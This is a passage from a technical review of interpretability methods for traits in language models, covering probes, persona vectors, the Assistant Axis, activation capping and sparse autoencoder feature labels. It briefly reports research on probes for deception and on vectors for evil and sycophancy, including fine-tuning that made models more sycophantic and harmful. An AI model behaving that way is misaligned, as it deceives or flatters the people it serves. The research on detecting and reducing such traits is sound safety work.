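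Another useful test compares a probe with a classifier that uses only word counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On the main test, the probe was right on 94.0% of queries and the word-count classifier on 83.3%. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probe was right on 60.5% and the classifier on 38.6%. The probe clearly uses more than word counts, but its accuracy was still about a third lower on the misleading queries. Similarly, the probes for harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

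To test for deception, Bajwa and Poesio put the same unfinished fact, such as a sentence about Pluto, after a system prompt that calls the assistant either honest or deceptive. They trained the probe only on the tokens of the fact, so the wording was identical in both cases. But self-attention can carry information about the word "deceptive" from the system prompt into those tokens, so the probe may detect the instruction rather than an intention to deceive. A probe can also pass all these tests even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

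### Probes for the Big Five

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built probes that predict a score for each personality trait. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. They used the explanations as character descriptions, and recorded the model's activations as it answered ten ordinary questions with a description in its prompt. The questions included describing a hard decision and naming the primary colours. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression to predict scores from activations.

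The fit proves little, because the regression has 8,192 weights and at most 41 averaged activations to fit, one for each possible total on ten five-point items. It could fit shuffled scores just as closely. A test on new prompts, which described a personality with adjectives, gives more useful evidence. The directions separated adjectives for the high and low poles of every trait, most clearly in the middle and late layers. This rules out pure memorisation, but a direction that tracks trait words would give the same result.

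The same directions steered the model in a narrow setting. When asked to choose five of ten statements about itself, the model shifted from introverted to extraverted ones as the steering got stronger. Five of the ten statements came from the original questionnaire. Steering had no observable effect when the prompt also described an extraverted character, and the researchers saw little change in open-ended answers.

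### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference in means between a model's own answers when it shows a trait and when it does not. In outline, the pipeline in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) and its close relatives works like this:

1. Researchers supply a trait, such as "evil", and a description of it in words.
2. A language model writes system prompts that call for the trait, others that call for its opposite, and questions that should bring out the difference.
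3. The model under study answers each question under each prompt.
4. A judge model scores how strongly the answers show the trait, which lets researchers discard those in which the model refused to play along.
5. Researchers average the activations over the answers' tokens and subtract: v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | opposite).
6. They choose a layer, for instance by testing where steering changes the answers most without making them incoherent.

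Researchers monitor the trait by projecting new activations onto the vector, h·v/‖v‖, and steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to the Big Five, but uses neutral prompts as well as the two opposed sets.

Anthropic tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Steering with each vector produced the matching behaviour. In a monitoring test, system prompts ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection onto the trait's vector, measured before the answer began, predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a vector that only detected the instruction to be evil would also pass the test.

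The fine-tuning experiments are more convincing because they involve no such instruction. Training on wrong answers to maths problems made the models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Steering against the vectors afterwards reduced the traits but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Steering towards the unwanted trait *during* training worked better, with little or no loss on MMLU. Because the steering already pushed the model towards the trait, training did not have to change the weights as much in that direction.

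The vectors also predicted which training data would strengthen an unwanted trait. From a large set of real conversations, the researchers selected samples that a trait's vector predicted would strengthen it, samples predicted to weaken it, and random samples. Models trained on the samples predicted to strengthen the trait showed more of it than models trained on random samples, even after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait.

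Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried the recipe on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They used five prompts for each behaviour and five against it, with 20 questions each, and took the activations at layer 15 of 32. A judge scored how well the answers showed the target, from 0 to 100:

| Target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
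| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That is plausible, but personality traits peaked lower than archetypes in their own search over steering strengths, which complicates the conclusion. Steering also produced less relevant and less coherent answers than prompting did, so an answer can evidently score high on extraversion while ignoring the question. Averaged over all behaviours, relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, while coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

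They also found that the gap between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector steered the model (r = −0.045). Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with SAE features.

A persona vector can mix several properties because it includes every average difference between the two sets of answers. Evil answers, for example, may be crueller, ruder and more theatrical than the others. An SAE could in principle separate these properties. Its encoder handles short difference vectors badly, so comparing the persona vector with each feature's decoder direction is safer than running it through the encoder.

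### The Assistant Axis

Each persona vector is built from a single trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the main ways in which many characters differ. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, partly played it or did not play it. For each role, they averaged the activations over the fully played answers to get one role vector, and over the partly played answers to get another.

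The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on it were very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default assistant character was almost at one end of this component, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading components.

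Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for fully played roles. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim a human life story, and stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the assistant end of the axis, while conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI moved them away from it. The latest user message predicted a reply's position on the axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), so much of this drift may be a response to the current message rather than a gradual shift.

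Across roles, a model's position on the axis correlated moderately with its later rate of harmful answers (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Distance from the assistant end is still not the same as harmfulness, because angels and demons were about equally far from it, but a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers.

To keep a model near its default, the researchers use activation capping:

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

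Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2·v to raise the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. On prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the model's scores on four benchmarks. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and τ from many settings, so the 60% figure probably overstates the effect somewhat.

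### Which layers separate personas

Capping worked best at fairly late layers, 46–53 of 64 in Qwen and 56–71 of 80 in Llama. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three 32-layer models statements that fit or do not fit 14 personas, covering the Big Five, ethical theories and political views. They compared the last-token activations of the two groups of statements at each layer. The groups were also furthest apart in late layers, in the final third of each model.

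Part of this growth may have little to do with personas. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activation vectors tend to get longer with depth, and the distances between them grow too. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the groups rose from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.57 at layer 31. The silhouette score rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. It compares distances within and between groups, so it does not depend on the overall length of the vectors. The score of 0.50 at layer 1 also suggests that wording alone partly separates the statements.

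Cintas and colleagues then searched the last layer for individual coordinates that respond to each persona. The five ethical personas shared 17.6% of the 4,096 coordinates, while the Big Five personas shared 7.6%. They take this to mean that the model's representations of ethical views overlap more than those of the Big Five. But the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, and choosing different ones could change these percentages. They also note that their findings are correlations. A layer that separates personas well is not necessarily the best place to steer, and Bas and Novak got high trait scores by steering in the middle of the network.

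### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each. The detection test measures how well a method identifies new texts that contain the concept. In the steering test, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the final score zero.

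| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Using the training examples instead of the labels to choose the SAE feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the gap in detection therefore came from bad labels, not missing features. Wu and colleagues also note that automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss abstract concepts.

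Word counts scored 0.914, so methods can do well on the detection test mostly by noticing vocabulary. The test gives little evidence about which method would recognise agreeableness in a text without kind-sounding words. In steering, the probe did worse than the SAE features even though it was excellent at detection, much as the toy example would suggest. The difference in means did better but still fell far short of prompting. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering, and it came closest to matching fine-tuning.

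A later steering test found a wider gap between averages and SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite CLaS-Bench, a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. A difference in means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE features. As they point out, the two scores come from different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap.

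### Sparse features as inputs to a probe

A single feature may be the wrong unit to test if a trait is spread over several. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs more fairly by training probes on groups of features. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They expected these probes to have an advantage when training data are scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe on a few meaningful features should overfit less than one on thousands of raw activation values.

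The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a choice of five ordinary methods improved results. To avoid picking a winner by luck, they chose the method that did best on validation data before looking at the test data. With plenty of training data, the SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it to the options slightly lowered average test performance. With scarce or unbalanced data, it brought no meaningful gain. With mislabelled data, where validation results are unreliable, they compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one and found it no better. SAE probes also did worse on eight tasks with altered test texts, such as texts in a different language.

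Some other studies report that SAE features classify text better than raw activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. An SAE probe that pools over all tokens has an advantage over an ordinary probe that reads only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added learned pooling to the ordinary probe, the apparent advantage shrank.

### Replies and improved SAEs

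The strongest reply to AxBench concerns how features are labelled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of Gemma-2-9B with the tags people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active on many tokens of posts with that tag and on few tokens of other posts. They dropped rare tags and features with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA but still below prompting.

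This shows that some SAE features steer far better than the AxBench average. But AxBench sampled its concepts at random from the existing labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that theirs were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between prompting and features mostly closed on the part of the score that measures the concept itself. The result means that a good extraversion feature would probably work, but it doesn't show that one exists.

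Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two newer SAE designs that address other weaknesses. Nested SAEs organise features at several scales, and temporal SAEs favour features that change smoothly from token to token. Both designs suit traits, which are broad and persist through a text. But a smooth feature might only follow a persistent topic, so Lamsiyah and colleagues propose varying repeated words and continuity of meaning separately.

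### When each method is useful

For a trait that researchers can name and illustrate, a probe is the natural choice for detection and a difference in means for steering. Both need few examples. AxBench used 144 per concept, and Bas and Novak used 200 per behaviour. Prompting is often the better way to change behaviour, so steering is mainly useful for testing what a direction does, or for cases where prompting won't work, such as during training.

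Probes and averaged directions require researchers to choose a concept in advance, while an SAE can find concepts nobody specified. Other methods can also turn up unexpected results. Lu and colleagues first found the Assistant Axis as an unlabelled component, although their method could only reveal differences among the roles they had chosen. Anthropic's sycophancy vector unexpectedly picked out requests for romantic roleplay. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to spot flaws in datasets, then got similar results with ordinary probes.

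Wu and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. For example, researchers might use an SAE to discover that fine-tuning has made a model more sarcastic, which no one had thought to check. They could then collect sarcastic and plain answers on many topics, compute a difference in means, and use it to monitor later versions of the model.

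## How do features get their names, and how often are the names wrong?

A feature has only a number until a person or, more often, a language model works out what it responds to and gives it a label such as "sarcasm". These labels have no single error rate, partly because a label can fit a feature's strongest activity but not its weaker activity. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a label a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, and the evidence on labelling errors supports that view.

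### How automated labelling works

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues recorded each feature's strength on 50,000 fragments of web text. They took the 20 fragments on which a feature was strongest, showed five of them to GPT-4 with the strength on each token, and asked when the feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline on the same idea:

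1. Run ten million tokens of web text through the language model and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it.
3. Mark the active tokens, list their strengths, and ask a second model (Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of the pattern.
4. Give the description to a scorer model and test how well it can tell which other passages activate the feature.

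Short passages work well for features that respond to words and phrases, but Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer text, which could include a trait that only emerges over a conversation. Rare features are also hard to label. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the ten million tokens, and another 15% or so were active at most 200 times.

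### What the scores measure

There are several ways to carry out the last step:

| Method | The scorer's task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's strength on every token | Correlation with the real strengths |
| Detection | Decide whether a whole passage activates the feature | Share of correct answers, or AUROC |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the feature | Share of correct answers, or AUROC |
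| Intervention | Judge how well the label fits text written while the feature is steered | Rise in the label's probability compared with normal text |

Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The median score was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51. A typical label leads to a wrong answer on about a quarter of the passages, although some of those errors come from the scorer rather than the label.

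Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages makes it look more precise than it is. Suppose a scorer using the label accepts 55 of 100 passages that activate the feature and 5 of 100 that don't. It is right 75% of the time. If the feature is active on one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, then out of 100,000 passages the scorer would accept 55 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive ones. Only about 1% of the passages that fit the label would activate the feature.

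The methods can also disagree. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When the word "is" was marked in a sentence, the scorer could easily confirm that it fitted the label. But so many sentences contain such a verb that the label did not help predict which ones activate the feature.

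A feature's score also depends heavily on which passages happen to be in the sample. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while varying the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the labels. On the small model Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. To see whether individual features kept their scores, the researchers used the intraclass correlation:

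ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The numerator is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. An ICC of 1 means every feature gets the same score in every repetition, and an ICC near 0 means the differences between features are mostly noise. When only the random draw changed, the ICC for detection was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the larger Apertus-8B. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

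van der Ben and colleagues used only 320,000 tokens from each source, so rare features had few passages to draw from, and larger samples would probably give steadier scores. Even so, one published score for one trait feature is weak evidence that its label is right.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages. Its label fits all of the 50 strongest and 285 (30%) of the other 950, so it is right for 335 passages, or 33.5%. A model that sees only the top 50 can't detect the problem, and a test that uses only strong examples would give the label a nearly perfect score.

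Paulo and colleagues found a real case of this. The labelling model described one feature, based on its strongest examples, as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range of strengths also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A label that covered these raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature apparently responds to a string of letters as well as to a concept, and only the weaker examples showed this.

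Sampling the whole range is better on average, but it can hide a pattern. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. Examples from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

Zhang and colleagues count a feature as active at any strength above zero. In studies that do this, a feature could qualify mostly through weak activity, while its label, based on its strongest examples, describes something else.

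### Features and concepts that do not match one to one

Some features respond to several unrelated things. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists a feature whose label mentions "security" and "oz", probably the abbreviation for ounces. Its three strongest examples are all about security, so a label based on them alone would have left out "oz".

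If an SAE splits extraversion into separate features for talkativeness, parties and taking charge, the name "extraversion" is too broad for any one of them. Ablating a feature with that name might have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the trait.

Absorption creates gaps in what a feature covers. In a standard example, one feature represents words that start with S and a more specialised one represents the word "short". Because of the sparsity penalty, the general feature can stay off on "short". Its label, "words starting with S", fits every passage that activates it, so a labelling model that sees only those passages will miss the exception. Similarly, an agreeableness feature could stay off during apologies because an apology feature activates instead.

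Several features can also share one label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that human experts had given only 235 different labels to 722 features in two models, and that 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, and the experts' notes on these included "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages". On average, a label narrowed the choice to about seven equally likely features.

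The 82.1% figure is probably too high for SAEs in general. Most of the common labels in this collection concern singular and plural forms or gender, so the features were unusually similar. Some may also carry the same information at different layers, in which case they should share a label. But McCann is right that ordinary scoring cannot detect the problem, because a label that fits 101 features can score well on each of them.

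Labels in public databases tend to be broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compared labels for 2,000 features of Llama-3.1-8B and found that those on Neuronpedia, a widely used database, often gave similar descriptions to features with very different directions. If someone searches a database by keyword, as Berg and Lulla did for "narcissistic", the top result may be one of many features that share a label but have different effects.

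### Inputs and outputs

Most labels describe the text that activates a feature, but steering relies on the feature's effect on the text that comes next, and the two texts can be quite different. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The passages that activate it have no obvious theme, because many kinds of sentences can precede such a word. The label based on those passages scored only 0.6 on detection. Features in that layer with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look meaningless may have clear effects.

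Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, attribute the mismatch to the difference between a feature's encoder weights, which determine which inputs activate it, and its decoder weights, which produce its effect. The two need not have the same meaning, so an "agreeableness" label based on inputs predicts little about the effect of steering with the feature.

### Good scores for untrained models

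Feature labels can score well even when the language model has learned nothing, so the scores don't measure how much a model has learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia transformers with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and labelled 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these labels scored about as well as labels for the trained versions. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random starting list of numbers every time it appeared.

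A network with random weights still gives the word "papers" a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and the feature is easy to label. One such feature has a label about written documents, such as academic papers and court documents, but its strongest example is about abrasive papers used for sanding. The network could not have learned anything about documents, so the labelling model must have supplied that meaning.

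Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. In the random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens. The trained model also had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. A trait feature should belong to this group, so its spread over tokens is worth reporting alongside its label score.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a related test to the SAE itself. The researchers trained SAEs on ordinary language models but fixed part of each SAE, such as its feature directions, at or near random values. These SAEs reached an average label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Paulo and colleagues found that a completely untrained SAE scores much lower, with a median of about 0.55. Training the remaining parts evidently matters, but a high score does not show that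 the SAE has found the right directions.

### The surface cue problem

An accurate label can still mislead. Paulo and colleagues give an example of a feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 9B whose label begins "Adjectives describing a person's expertise or proficiency" and lists "experienced", "skilled", "knowledgeable" and "qualified". The label scored 0.88 on detection. A search for "expertise" would find this feature, but it seems to track a group of adjectives. These words are a surface cue for expertise, and people can be skilled without anyone describing them that way.

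Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that SAEs are especially likely to pick up such cues. The January preprint later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They studied features that supposedly represent reasoning and did not test traits. But traits also come with typical words, so the argument could apply to them too.

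The researchers model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and is spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. They assume that the SAE already has a feature for each of these directions. With the sparsity penalty λ, the best solution moves each strength towards zero by λ/2, and any strength below λ/2 becomes zero.

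Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.5, so each strength loses 0.25. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75. If the rest of the reasoning is spread over four directions, the typical strength is 0.5 in each, and about 42% of the signal's squared length survives. If it is spread over 100 directions, the typical strength is 0.1, and only about 0.2% survives. The SAE then represents the cue well but loses almost all of the rest of the reasoning. Unlike absorption, this effect does not require a narrower feature to take over from a broader one. The researchers prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

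The argument is weakest where it assumes that only the cue has a stable direction. If all reasoning, or all agreeable behaviour, shared a direction, the penalty would preserve that direction as easily as the cue. SAEs could end up with cues in the way the argument describes, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Testing candidate reasoning features

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

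- **Specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **No spurious correlation:** it is not active on other text that merely contains typical phrases, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Invariance:** it stays active when the same reasoning appears in different words or a different style.

Their contrastive selection of 100 features covers the first criterion. For the second, they found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary passages of 64 tokens, for instance three words at the start, and compared how strongly the feature activated on these passages and on 500 passages without insertions. They tried eight ways of inserting the text and kept the one with the largest effect.

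The study covers 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a ranking formula. In the 14 main configurations, the insertions triggered 45% to 90% of the candidates, which is the study's headline result. Including the other eight, which use different models or ranking formulas, widens the range to 43% to 96%.

These percentages include small effects, down to Cohen's *d* of 0.2. In the main configurations, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed large effects (*d* of at least 0.8), compared with at most 8% in the two Gemma 2 models. In one configuration, the insertions raised average strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so for many features a few inserted words reproduced only part of the response.

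Features that the insertions did not activate faced a harder test of the second and third criteria. Gemini 3 Pro used each feature's strongest examples to generate a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. False positives contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and had to activate the feature to at least half of its highest strength on reasoning text. False negatives kept the reasoning but changed the wording, and had to keep activation below 5% of that highest strength. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three of each.

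The researchers tested 248 features this way in the main configurations and judged none of them genuine. One feature seemed to respond to breaking a problem into parts, but it was also active on instructions for wrapping plates "separately" and cups "individually". Another was active on first-person plans such as "First, I need to determine", even when the speaker was only setting an alarm clock. It was inactive on a plain account of how to share 17 candies between two children.

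Some of these counterexamples are debatable. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning is about checking car tyres, and its speaker has to "figure out which tire looks low". That is simple practical reasoning, so a reasoning feature could correctly activate on it. Some of the paraphrases also summarise a solution instead of working towards it, so a planning feature could correctly stay inactive on them.

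It is also unclear how often the procedure would reject a correctly labelled feature, because a capable model with ten attempts may find exceptions to almost any label. Running the same test on a feature whose meaning nobody disputes would help answer this. The results do show that these features lack the clean, general meaning that a label like "reasoning" suggests. The researchers acknowledge that many features together might still represent reasoning.

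The study also includes a small steering test, in which the researchers amplified three of the features. They describe the result as minimal changes or degradations, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the steering probably damaged the model's ability to answer in a usable form, and the test provides little evidence about whether the features represent reasoning.

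### The same test for a trait

For an extraversion feature, the test could run as follows:

1. Use matched pairs to select the 100 features that are most active on outgoing reactions compared with reserved ones.
2. Find the words that activate each feature most, perhaps "energize", "upbeat" and "crowd". Insert three of them into passages that show no extraversion, such as a recipe or a reserved person's account of an evening at home. Insert unrelated words into the same passages as a control, because any odd insertion might change the activations.
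3. For features that pass, have a model write lively text with no outgoing person in it, such as an advertisement for a soft drink. The feature should stay inactive.
4. Have the model also describe outgoing behaviour in flat language: "I knew nobody at the table. By ten I had everyone's number and had arranged dinner for Thursday." The feature should be active.
5. Ask people who have not seen the activations to judge whether each text shows extraversion, so that the result does not depend on the writing model's idea of the trait.

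If a feature is inactive on one kind of outgoing behaviour, researchers should check whether a narrower feature is active there, which would suggest absorption. A feature that passes every step could still respond either to descriptions of a person with the trait or to text that displays the trait, so researchers would also have to vary who shows it.

### Better labels

One remedy is to read a feature's meaning from its weights. Liu and Deng compare the feature's encoder weights with the model's input tokens to see which words activate it, and its decoder weights with the output tokens to see which words it makes more likely. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the top output words include "freezer", "chilled" and "frozen". Earlier work used the output words to improve labels that a language model wrote, but Liu and Deng's method uses neither example texts nor a labelling model.

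The output words were checked by ablation. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a feature with a coherent set of words changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparison feature did. In Llama-3.1-8B, input words were informative mainly in the first third of the layers, and output words became informative later.

This method works for features tied to a small group of words. On average, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma-2 models passed the test for coherent output words, though the share depends on the thresholds. A feature for a broad trait might well fail, since agreeable people use all sorts of words. If a supposed agreeableness feature mainly promotes "kind", "gentle" and "warm", that is evidence that it is a trait-word feature.

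*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the decoder weights but produces a full description. The method inserts a feature's direction into a language model's activations and fine-tunes the later layers to describe the feature. The trained model can then label features it has not seen, including those of other SAEs. However, if the training descriptions were based on examples that strongly activate each feature, the model may learn to repeat the mistakes in those descriptions.

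Another remedy is to try to refute a label and then revise it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. For the "buffer" feature, a sentence about a protective barrier would be a much better test than a random inactive sentence, which might be about football and which almost any label would exclude. Their method refines a label over several rounds and lets it have separate parts for separate meanings. They report that this improves the labels.

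McCann proposes a test for labels that fit too many features. It takes a feature *f*, a similar feature *g*, one text that activates only *f* and another that activates only *g*. A judge model uses the label of *f* to pick the text more likely to activate *f*. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. For a supposed narcissism feature, the similar features might include ones for confidence, vanity and the word "narcissist". The test needs about 32 times as many judgements as ordinary detection, which is a lot for a million features but manageable for a shortlist of ten.

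## What shows that a feature causes a behaviour?

A feature can have an accurate label and still have no effect on what the model writes. The claim "this feature is linked to extraversion" could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

### Four claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Supporting result for extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: the feature and the behaviour occur together | Activation statistics | The feature is more active when replies are outgoing |
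| Sufficiency: adding the feature produces the behaviour | Steering | Replies become more outgoing |
| Necessity: removing the feature stops the behaviour | Ablation | An outgoing model becomes less outgoing |
| Natural mediation: the model uses the feature when nobody intervenes | Patching and attribution graphs | An instruction to be outgoing works partly by making the feature more active |

Patching means copying an activation, or one feature's strength, from one run of the model into another. An attribution graph maps the estimated influences between features on a particular prompt.

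A feature can correlate with a behaviour, be necessary for it, or be able to produce it, and any of these can be true without the others. A feature that detects outgoing users may correlate with outgoing replies without helping to produce them. If two features can each make a reply outgoing, neither is necessary. A direction that the model never uses could still produce outgoing text when a researcher adds it to the model's activations.

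Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt a two-part criterion from work by Freiesleben in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Under this criterion, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output. This is a reasonable minimum, but a feature could meet both conditions without helping to cause the behaviour when the model runs unmodified.

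### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separate input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model write about it. They start from the 20 words that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear among these words. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked of the 20 words becomes.

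In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. One early feature responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had little effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a late feature that promotes "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

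Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores from the AxBench steering test and report scores two to three times as high as AxBench's. Much of that gain did not come from filtering, because their unfiltered features already scored higher than AxBench's. Filtering raised their scores from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. It also drops the concepts whose features fail, while the scores for competing methods cover every concept.

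The output score is higher for features that promote a small set of words, so features for trait words tend to score higher than features for broad traits. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, but those layers could still contain features for broad traits.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested labels against a feature's effects. They steered a model with the labelled feature and, separately, with two random features, then had a judge model pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream features of Gemma-2-2B, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with ordinary labels, which are based on activating text, and 56.5% of the time with labels based on the words the feature promotes. Both the activating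 text and the promoted words matter for describing a feature. For example, one feature is active on sentences about business competition but promotes words about war, which fits phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features with the highest activation statistics are not the best for steering.

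### How much of a steering effect is specific?

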